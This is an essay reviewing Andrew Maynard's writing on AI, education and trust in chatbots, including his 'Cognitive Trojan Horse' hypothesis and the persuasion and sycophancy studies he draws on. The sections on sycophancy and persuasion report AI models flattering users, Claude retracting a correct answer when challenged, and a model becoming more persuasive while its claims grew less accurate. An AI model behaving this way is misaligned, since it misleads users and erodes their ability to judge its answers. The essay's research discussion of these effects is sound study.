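In April 2025 Maynard issued two long briefings on responsible innovation through the ASU Future of Being Human initiative. The title page of *Responsible Innovation and Responsible AI in an Era of Accelerated AI Development* (2025) lists "OpenAI o1/Deep Research" as the author and Maynard as reviewer and editor. The briefing, dated 5 April, discusses *AI 2027*, a scenario published two days earlier by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, in which AI systems speed up AI research until they far surpass people. It considers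 why traditional governance might fail in such a world. *Responsible Innovation and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the companion briefing, is a more general guide produced with the same division of labour.

The speed is impressive and helps to answer the complaint that responsible innovation is too slow for AI. But Maynard achieved it by leaving out the slowest part of the practice, talking to the people affected. He was open about how he made the briefings, and their covers include ChatGPT's warning about mistakes. The briefings are useful introductions, though a reader cannot tell which judgements he would defend as his own.

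### Four days with Deep Research

Deep Research, which OpenAI released in February 2025, searches the web for several minutes or longer and then writes a report with citations. After using it for a day, Maynard wondered when scholarship without AI would look like "an anachronism", according to the ASU Future of Being Human initiative's summary of his first post. He had been using it for short reports and papers, and wanted to know what more it could do.

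In *Can AI write your PhD dissertation for you?*, Maynard describes trying to have Deep Research both research and write a complete PhD dissertation. Four days later he was finishing the formatting of a 400-page document, which he made available to readers. He wrote that "for all its flaws" it had blown him away.

He was more guarded in *Artisanal Intellectual*, a podcast episode from the same period, in which he and Leahy discussed their frustrations with the tool and suggested improvements. They also worried about relying on it too much, and defended the value of searching for knowledge. They drew on the philosopher Martin Heidegger's idea of enframing, in which technology leads people to see everything as a resource to use. A doctorate trains a person as well as producing a dissertation, but someone who thinks this way will regard the dissertation as 400 pages that a university needs,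 and a quicker way of getting them as plain progress. Maynard already had a doctorate, so the four days did not train a new scholar.

The trial was an informal test of scholarship. Maynard chose the task, steered the tool and judged the result, and he has supervised enough research to steer well. An examining committee would have asked what was new in the dissertation and questioned the candidate on it. Checking the citations could also take longer than the four days (96 hours) Maynard spent on the whole project. If the document had two citations a page and each took ten minutes to check, a reader would need about 133 hours to check all 800.

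Other early users found faults that are easy to miss in a long, fluent document. In *The shallowness of Deep Research*, Kucharski asked the tool to collect individual measurements of immune responses to a Covid variant from published studies. He knew that a paper he had worked on contained hundreds of them, but the table the tool returned was disappointing. He had deliberately kept the instructions loose because good PhD students don't need to be told "don't invent data". Kucharski's check against something he already knew is a better guide to whether anyone should rely on the tool than Maynard's trial, which measured how much it could write.

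Long projects were still causing trouble ten months later, in December 2025, when Crooked Timber's *Adventures with Deep Research* described a report that began well and then failed. One reader, responding to a complaint that the models lose track of long texts they have written, recommended saving every prompt and response in a version control system. Another pointed out that long before chatbots existed, scholars were citing works they hadn't read by copying other people's citations, and that invented references now expose the habit.

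The tools of late 2026 have changed much of this. Agents can now keep their own files, work in teams and carry on for much longer, so the flaws of February 2025 shouldn't be taken as limits on what AI can contribute to a dissertation. Computers can check proofs in mathematics, but examiners still have to judge the argument of a dissertation on, say, how a town should govern its police, because no program can check it. They will learn less about the candidate from the text than they once did, and may learn more from a long oral examination.

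### From playpens to playgrounds

Maynard wrote answers to frequently asked questions about ChatGPT for his colleagues in 2023, and by 2024 he was writing about what universities were for. In a post of 10 March 2024, he disagreed with the historian Yuval Noah Harari's suggestion that nobody knows what to teach young people for the future. A week later he wrote about how universities should teach, asking whether they were putting undergraduates in playpens when the students needed playgrounds. A playpen keeps a child safe by limiting what the child can do, while a playground also has boundaries but lets children invent their own games and take small risks.

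He was not yet sure that generative AI belonged there. On 5 May 2024 he asked whether it was more like a BlackBerry or an iPhone, and whether it was mature enough to be rushed into every part of education. The BlackBerry was an early smartphone that many offices adopted before the iPhone displaced it. A school that rebuilt its courses around the first generation of chatbots might likewise have committed to a technology that would be displaced.

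By 2025 he was more worried about universities holding students back. In the ASU Future of Being Human initiative's *AI in Higher Education*, he applies the playground metaphor to AI, crediting it to Mitch Resnick of MIT and to Marina Umaschi Bers, whose work inspired Resnick. He argues that universities cannot treat advanced models as just another classroom tool, because these models can simulate thinking, reasoning and independent problem-solving. Many teachers also know less about AI than their students do. He concludes that universities restrict students' freedom to learn through curiosity and experiment "at our peril".

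He took the argument further at the 2025 Yidan Prize conference, run by the foundation behind an international education award. In an article for the foundation that April, Maynard (2025), in *The future of being human*, asks three questions:

1. What makes us who we are, if machines can imitate much of what seemed distinctly human?
2. How do people create value when intelligence is "free"?
3. How can education prepare future generations to create value that means something to them?

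On the second question, Maynard grants that AI costs money to build and run, and that "free" oversimplifies. He means that anyone with a phone may soon have access to more intelligence than a human teacher can offer, when only the wealthy could once buy it. But access alone has never been enough for learning. Public libraries have long offered more knowledge than any teacher has, and most people still needed someone to suggest what to read next and notice when they had misunderstood what they read. A chatbot can do some of this too, but the student still has to do the learning.

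His posts that August were more practical. One offered frightened teachers a plan for surviving GPT-5, OpenAI's new model. In another he told them to stop asking students to show their prompt, because the original prompt is not very useful. A student might begin with a lazy request and then spend two hours challenging the model's replies, or begin with a clever one and copy the first reply. A week later he was trying out ChatGPT to find evidence of learning in students' long, meandering conversations with AI. This method covers more of the student's work, but a student who knows the conversation will be assessed can stage it.

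Up to November 2024, his posts on education mostly concerned what students learn. On 9 November 2025, Maynard (2025) asked on Bluesky, a social network, whether universities should do more about the mental health risks of AI, and answered that emerging concerns suggested they should. Mass General Brigham's *Study Finds Students with Highest Distress Use AI for Mental Health* gives this view some support. In the survey, 18 per cent of college students said they had used AI for mental health, and those with more severe symptoms were more likely to do so. A university therefore cannot assume that its most vulnerable students use chatbots only for essays, although the survey does not show that AI made anyone worse, because distressed people look for help in many places. A university has a stronger duty to act if it supplies the chatbot, as ASU has done since it announced a partnership with OpenAI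 in January 2024.

Later that month he began serialising a short story, "Letters from the Department of Intellectual Craft", about what it means to be an academic when AI can do so much of the thinking.

The playground metaphor cannot establish that restrictions cause harm to students. A student with complete freedom can ask a chatbot for an explanation or for a finished essay, so the amount of freedom may matter less than whether the student does the thinking. A strict course in which a chatbot sets exercises might teach more than an open one in which it completes them. Maynard could fairly object that tests of learning miss the curiosity and confidence he hopes for, but he would then need another way to tell whether the playground approach was working.

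Ellis objects more directly in *Is your university's responsible AI policy undermining your students' learning?* He argues that only an expert can follow an instruction to use AI well, so universities should "build expertise first". In Maynard's own dissertation trial, for example, he could see flaws in the 400 pages because he had spent decades reading and writing research, but a first-year student might have missed them. One compromise would be to have students attempt a problem alone, then use AI however they like, and finally explain what it got wrong. They could still experiment freely, but they would have their own attempt to compare with the AI's answer.

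### *AI and the Art of Being Human*

Maynard's third book for general readers, written with Jeffrey Abbott, came out on 14 October 2025. Abbott is an investor and co-founder of Blitzscaling Ventures, which shares its name with *Blitzscaling*, a 2018 book in which Hoffman and Chris Yeh advise start-ups to put speed ahead of efficiency. He therefore came from close to the culture Maynard had criticised that spring. Maynard and Abbott's book has 13 chapters and 21 tools, built around curiosity, intentionality, clarity and care. It opens with a passage credited to Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, which begins "I am the mirror that shows you were never meant to be machines".

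Abbott and Maynard (2025), in *AI and the Art of Being Human*, use invented characters because they think real experience with AI is still too new to guide anyone. In the first story, Elena, who runs a start-up in Munich, asks a chatbot to finish a sentence in an investor pitch. It supplies her company's secret metric and a revenue target from her private notes. She then types a few words about a darkroom, and it describes the yellow stool her father built for her, which she has never mentioned to anyone.

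The authors then ask what makes people unique if machines can mirror them "this perfectly". But a language model has no information about a stool that nobody has told it about. It can generate a plausible childhood, which may be close enough to startle someone, but Elena's chatbot gets the details exactly right. Elena herself considers a more ordinary explanation for the secret metric, that somebody leaked it. Today an assistant with access to her email and files could also find the figures, so checking its permissions would be more useful than questioning her identity. The authors say that stories let them explore what could be as well as what is, which is a reasonable use of fiction, but it makes Elena's shock weak evidence about machines.

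The technology in the next story is plausible. Wei Lin, a fifteen-year-old in Singapore, shows his art teacher, Lia, a self-portrait that an AI app has improved by correcting the proportions and making him look more confident than he is. Lia asks to see both versions, then asks which looks more like how he feels. He chooses the messy original but says he wants to feel like the other one.

The ASU Future of Being Human initiative's *AI and the Art of Being Human* page lists the Human Qualities Spectrum among its tools, for working out what AI can replicate and what remains a person's own. Wei Lin's portrait is a good example to practise on. Proportion and shading go at the replicable end, because the app already does them better than he does. The confident expression belongs in the middle, since the app drew it but it matters only because he would like to have it. His judgement about which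 picture resembles his feelings goes at the far end, because the app could guess at the answer but the feelings are his. Lia might then let the app teach him shading and ask him to redraw the eyes himself.

This is a helpful way to start a classroom conversation. It is less reliable as a guide to what is uniquely human, because AI can replicate more abilities as models improve, and someone who bases their identity on the abilities that remain may have to revise it every year. Wei Lin's judgement is a safer basis, since it would still be his even if a machine could predict it perfectly. The stories are invented, so they cannot show that any of the tools work.

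The preview edition has several pages of praise, some of it from Yeh, who co-wrote *Blitzscaling*. Athene Donald, a Cambridge physicist, gave a more independent response on her blog. In a message that Maynard shared in November 2025, she said the book had prompted her to question what makes her human.

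## The 2026 hypothesis about why people trust chatbots

*The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, a 15-page paper Maynard posted in January 2026, proposes that chatbots may win people's trust without deceiving them. Maynard argues that the traits that make a chatbot useful, such as fluency, helpfulness and having nothing obvious to gain, are also traits people associate with a trustworthy speaker. The title compares chatbots to the wooden horse that got Greek soldiers into Troy, except that Maynard's horse hides nothing and is let in because it looks just like a good gift.

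Maynard says that even a perfectly accurate chatbot could weaken people's judgement. His hypothesis is separate from the worries that chatbots make things up, pursue their own goals or serve propagandists, and he sets aside deliberate manipulation, the subject of his *Ex Machina* chapter. He grants that trusting a chatbot is often beneficial, as when someone who can't afford a lawyer gets reasonable legal information. He worries that people who stop checking a chatbot's answers where they are good will also stop where they are bad, but he cites no study that tests this empirical claim.

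### Epistemic vigilance

Epistemic vigilance is the set of mental checks people use to look for reasons to doubt what others tell them. The anthropologist Dan Sperber and six colleagues described it in 2010. In their account, people run these checks while they are still taking in a sentence. They judge whether the speaker is competent and well-meaning, notice hesitation or excessive confidence, and compare the claim with what they know. Some of these checks appear to be innate, but people learn others, such as suspicion of salespeople.

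Maynard adds that vigilance is a search for reasons to doubt, not reasons to trust. If nothing raises doubt, the listener provisionally accepts the claim, because examining every claim would take too much effort. He compares this to an immune system that misses a new virus because nothing on its surface matches a known threat.

This step fits awkwardly with his sources. He starts by rejecting the idea that people believe what they hear unless they have a specific reason to doubt it, then brings back something very similar. He also cites Hugo Mercier, one of Sperber's co-authors, for evidence that people are sceptical of unfamiliar sources, and chatbots were unfamiliar when they first appeared. A chatbot must therefore show signs of competence and goodwill as well as avoid suspicion, and most of the paper is about these signs. The difference affects what developers should do. They should make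 models express doubt where they are unreliable if the problem is a lack of warning signs, but make them less charming if the problem is too many friendly signs.

### Honest non-signals

Maynard calls these traits "honest non-signals". They are honest because the chatbot really has them, and non-signals because they do not indicate what they would in a person.

Suppose a homeowner asks a structural engineer whether a kitchen wall supports the floor above. She answers fluently because she has inspected hundreds of walls like it. When he asks about the old ceiling tiles, which may contain asbestos, she hesitates and tells him to have them tested. The change in her manner shows him where her knowledge ends. He then asks a chatbot both questions and gets two equally polished answers in the same friendly tone, so he can't tell from the prose which answer is better founded.

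Suppose, for illustration, that half the people he might ask know the answer, and that 90 per cent of those who know it sound fluent, as do 20 per cent of those who don't. A fluent reply should then raise his confidence from 50 to 82 per cent. Now suppose the chatbot is also right half the time, but always fluent. Its fluency should leave his confidence at 50 per cent, so if he judges it as he would a person, he will be 32 points too confident. If the chatbot were right 95 per cent of the time, its record would give him an excellent reason to trust it, but its fluency still would not.

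Advertisers also produce signals that take little effort, such as claiming that a coffee is the best in the world, and people have learned to discount them. Maynard thinks people don't discount chatbots' answers in the same way because the answers look as if they took expertise to produce. A chatbot also has no visible stake in what the user believes, unlike an advertiser, who plainly wants a sale. And instead of giving everyone the same message, as an advertisement does, a chatbot responds to the particular question, which would take a person some effort.

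The first of these differences may not last. Once users who have watched a chatbot produce a flawless page in ten seconds understand how little effort it took, the honest non-signal becomes an ordinary cheap signal by the paper's definition. Maynard's best reply is that fluency affects people's judgement without their noticing. He cites a 2017 study by Nadarevic and Aßfalg as evidence that the effect survives explicit warnings, but according to the study's title, warnings reduce the effect. The study also concerned statements that seemed truer because people had seen them before, not because they were well written.

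### The four mechanisms

The first mechanism is fluency without understanding. People tend to judge a statement as truer when it is easy to process, and Maynard cites research that found this even among people who had the knowledge to judge it correctly. This habit is reasonable when listening to people, because it is hard to talk fluently about a complicated subject without knowing it. But a language model writes false sentences as smoothly as true ones. Maynard attributes this to the model having no inner state of doubt, though he needs only the weaker claim that the style of the text does not vary with its reliability.

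Chatbots also appear warm and competent without having anything at stake. A person who is kind to a stranger gives up time and risks being hurt or exploited, and an expert has earned a reputation in work where they could have failed. Good experts also say when a question is outside their field. The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Overconfident AI* (2026), complained that AI tools "do not rate their own confidence accurately", which makes them less useful to mathematicians. Developers could improve this, and Maynard also wants them to build in honest signs of uncertainty.

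The third mechanism extends the idea of cognitive offloading, the use of outside help to reduce mental effort, as with a shopping list or a calculator. Maynard points out that people can also hand over evaluation, by asking a chatbot whether an argument is good or a source reliable. The user then exercises little vigilance of their own. But people also hand over evaluation when they ask a doctor about a health story in a newspaper, and this is usually wise. Whether handing it to a chatbot does harm depends on how well the chatbot judges and on whether users can still judge for themselves when they need to.

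The last mechanism is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users or please them even when that makes its answers less accurate. Developers train models partly on human ratings, and raters like to hear that they are right. In a study first posted in 2023 that Maynard cites, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that raters sometimes preferred a convincingly written sycophantic answer to a correct one. Reward models, the programs that score answers during training, also sometimes scored the sycophantic answer higher. Developers have since replaced the models of that period, so the study is better evidence of how the problem arose than of how bad it is now.

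Human flatterers usually want something. Wavell Room (2025), a British defence commentary site, attributes flattery in the armed forces to career ambition and a desire to please authority. It describes efforts to let subordinates challenge their superiors without fear of reprisal, and contrasts human flattery with AI's "soulless sycophancy". Protection from reprisal would not stop a model's flattery, because a model has no career to protect. Maynard thinks this lack of a motive also makes the flattery harder to notice.

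*Honest Non-Signals* (Mishra, 2026), a sympathetic response from a colleague of Maynard's at ASU, gives a good example. The Ebbinghaus illusion makes two equal circles look different in size. Mishra altered it so that one circle really was larger, and Claude correctly said so. When he asked whether it was the usual illusion, Claude apologised and said the circles were the same size. An apology from a person would suggest that they had reconsidered, but Mishra thinks this one showed only that apologies tend to follow challenges in the text a model learns from. He knew the second answer was wrong because he had altered the image himself, but most users don't have that advantage.

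### Who should be most vulnerable

Maynard expects weaker effects when

- someone has warned users that the system may be unreliable or trying to mislead them;
- users know that a decision is important and think it through deliberately;
- they have repeatedly seen the system make mistakes and received clear feedback;
- they know the subject well;
- they are comparing the answer with other sources.

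He also speculates that cognitively sophisticated people may be more vulnerable, which he calls the "intelligent user trap". They use AI more, so they have more chances to be influenced. They may be confident of noticing mistakes but watch for the wrong kind. A programmer, for example, might catch an invented function name but miss how the chatbot has framed the whole problem. People who work closely with a chatbot may also start to treat its suggestions as their own thoughts. Finally, clever people are good at finding reasons for what they already believe. Maynard cites Dan Kahan's finding that more numerate people were more politically polarised because they used their skill selectively. That research was about political loyalties, and it is unclear whether people defend a chatbot's suggestions as strongly.

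Maynard admits that nobody has tested this speculation and that experience could equally make sophisticated users better at judging AI. But the speculation and his condition about expertise together make the hypothesis difficult to refute, because the condition fits if experts are harder to mislead and the trap fits if they are easier to mislead. A fair test would specify the errors in advance. For example, researchers could predict that programmers will reject more faulty code than beginners do, but accept the chatbot's framing of a problem at least as often.

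### What the persuasion experiments found

Maynard opens the paper with a study of nearly 77,000 people and 19 language models. He says it found that AI-generated messages changed attitudes significantly more than human-written equivalents, but the experiments he cites did not make this comparison. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, published by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues in *Science* in December 2025, reports experiments in which British adults talked to a model told to persuade them of one of 707 political positions. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Some participants read a 200-word message instead, but an AI had written that too.

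The article does suggest that AI could outdo even elite human persuaders, but this is an inference from its results, not something it tested directly. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a direct test, a 2025 paper by Schoenegger and colleagues, *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) also compares AI with real campaign advertisements, and concludes that it can be a powerful alternative to them. Maynard may therefore be right about AI and human persuaders, though he cites the wrong study.

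The average persuasive effect in the *Science* study was 9.4 points. A month later, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained, so Maynard's description of the results as short-term is too cautious. Hackenburg and colleagues also measured what made the models more persuasive.

| Change | Gain in persuasion (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| A conversation instead of a written message, GPT-4.5 | 3.60 |
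| A conversation instead of a written message, GPT-4o | 2.94 |
| Choosing each reply with a second model trained to predict persuasion, open-source models | 2.32 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, compared with a basic instruction to persuade | 2.29 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
| Tailoring the argument to the individual | 0.43 |

Using facts was the most persuasive of the rhetorical strategies. The number of checkable claims in a conversation accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in persuasion between conditions. Deep canvassing, a technique that relies on sympathetic listening, did worse than telling the model to be persuasive. This counts against warmth as an explanation, although the researchers note that people may find AI less empathic than a person using the same technique.

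People may have changed their minds because they heard relevant evidence, in which case their vigilance may have been working properly. Alternatively, the quantity of facts may have impressed them. Someone who can make 25 checkable claims in a nine-minute conversation has probably studied the subject, but a model can easily do it on almost any subject. Quantity of information would then be another honest non-signal, and a more important one than warmth. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts, it became more persuasive, but the accuracy of its claims fell from 78 to 62 per cent. People evidently did not discount the extra claims enough to cancel their effect.

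Maynard doesn't mention the result that most helps his hypothesis. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but the share of its claims that were accurate was about 12.5 percentage points lower. The two differed only in post-training, the stage at which a developer shapes a model's behaviour. OpenAI was presumably trying to make the assistant better, not more persuasive, so this looks like the side effect of ordinary optimisation that the hypothesis predicts. But the comparison covers only two versions, and the researchers had instructed both to persuade, whereas Maynard is concerned with assistants meant only to help.

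Maynard used Claude 4.5 as a research and writing assistant for the paper and says he independently verified all its claims and citations, but the mistake about human-written messages remained. He may have made it himself, since scholars often misdescribe studies without help from AI. If Claude made it, an experienced scientist missed a chatbot's error while writing about that danger.

### Losing the habit of saying "I don't know"

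The paper's evidence on offloading is weaker, as Maynard acknowledges. Michael Gerlich's 2025 study of 666 people found lower critical thinking scores among those who used AI more often. AI use may have weakened their thinking, but people who dislike critical thinking may be more drawn to AI, and time pressure could explain both the AI use and the lower scores.

Experiments published six months after Maynard's paper are more informative, because the researchers controlled who had access to AI. *AI advice suppresses people’s willingness to say “I don’t know”* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 participants were asked difficult questions and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. With AI available, participants almost stopped saying "I don't know". They were right about a third as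 often as participants without AI, yet their confidence nearly doubled.

Accuracy fell partly because of the design, since anyone who followed the advice was bound to be wrong. In ordinary use, the same willingness to follow a good model would often improve people's answers. The rise in confidence is stronger evidence for Maynard's hypothesis, because participants had apparently let the AI decide whether they knew enough to answer, which is close to what he means by handing over evaluation. The results also partly support his condition about important decisions. When Marcoccia and colleagues rewarded right answers and penalised wrong ones, participants followed the AI less and declined to answer more often, though they still declined far less often than people without AI.

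### Automation bias

Psychologists have known for decades that people rely too much on automated systems, a tendency called automation bias. Pilots and doctors sometimes follow a machine's recommendation without checking it, even when checking would be easy. Automation bias could explain much of what worries Maynard without reference to a chatbot's warmth or fluency.

Maynard replies that automation bias is a failure to check a recommendation that people know comes from a machine, usually in a structured task. He thinks conversation with a chatbot triggers the social judgements people make about one another, so they form the wrong kind of trust before they even consider checking. This is a real difference, but the best new evidence doesn't depend on it. Marcoccia and colleagues found the same drop in "I don't know" answers whether participants asked for the AI's advice or it simply appeared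 on the screen. Unrequested advice is more like a cockpit warning than a conversation with a friendly expert.

Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by giving people the same wrong answers from a friendly chatbot, a terse machine readout, and a human adviser. If the chatbot and the readout misled people equally, automation bias would be enough to explain the result. Maynard's hypothesis would gain support if the chatbot misled more people than the readout, especially if people trusted its fluent answers as they would a person's.

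Some people may also choose AI because they distrust the alternatives. Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025), in *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans*, asked 55 Colombian students whom they would consult in 30 situations. The students chose adults 35 per cent of the time and AI 28 per cent, preferring AI for factual questions and people for social and moral ones. Those with less trust in priests, peers and adults were more likely to choose AI. The sample was small and the situations were hypothetical, but students who choose different sources for different kinds of question are comparing those sources, which suggests that they have not simply stopped being vigilant.

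### Whose interests?

Apparent disinterest is one of Maynard's main honest non-signals, but the companies that provide chatbots want customers, and some may want to steer them. The security expert Bruce Schneier made this argument in 2023. As Willison (2023) summarizes it, people are inclined to trust chat interfaces because the interfaces imitate humans, and this trust exposes users to the "profit-seeking biases baked into them". Schneier proposed publicly funded models with political accountability as a remedy.

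Maynard concedes in a parenthesis that the organisations deploying AI may have their own interests, but still treats the chatbot's lack of self-interest as genuine. This is like calling a shop assistant disinterested because the shop pays a salary rather than commission. Sycophancy also makes it harder to separate the model from its provider, since a company benefits when customers enjoy its product and come back. A commercial chatbot's apparent disinterest can therefore be an ordinary misleading signal.

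The rest of the hypothesis still holds despite this objection. If users overlook the provider's interests, their vigilance fails as Maynard predicts. But the remedy is different, because research he cites on persuasion has found that people become more critical when they recognise an attempt to persuade them. A notice that the provider earns money from a recommendation might help users more than a lesson on how language models work.

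### Learning new cues

Maynard takes seriously the possibility that people may learn to judge chatbots, as they learned to distrust advertising. He says that much of human vigilance is learned and so could adapt fairly quickly, though he leaves open whether chatbots offer any reliable cues to learn. Some evidence suggests that people are already wary. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of experiments, reports that labelling arguments as AI-generated can make them less persuasive. But a label makes people more suspicious of both good and bad answers, and does not help them tell the two apart.

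People need feedback to learn to spot a chatbot's mistakes, and the feedback they get is poor. A driver who follows bad directions soon finds out, but someone who accepts a misleading summary of a book may never learn that it was wrong. Models also change quickly, so a cue that worked last year, such as an invented reference, may be rare in the next version while subtler errors remain. As models improve, mistakes become less common, so more trust is reasonable. But users also get less practice at spotting mistakes, and the remaining ones may be harder to catch.

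Maynard suggests teaching "vigilance literacy", which means helping people recognise when their own judgement may be failing. Mishra similarly wants AI education to explain why fluent text feels true and why an apology seems meaningful, as well as how models work. An explanation alone may not be enough, since people can understand an illusion and still see it. Teachers could instead have students write down how confident they are in a chatbot's answers before checking them, to find out where they were too trusting. Maynard also points to work by Zana Buçinca and colleagues on interfaces that make people engage with a problem before they see the AI's answer. Such interfaces would directly interrupt people's habit of handing over their judgement, but would also remove some of the convenience that makes people use chatbots.
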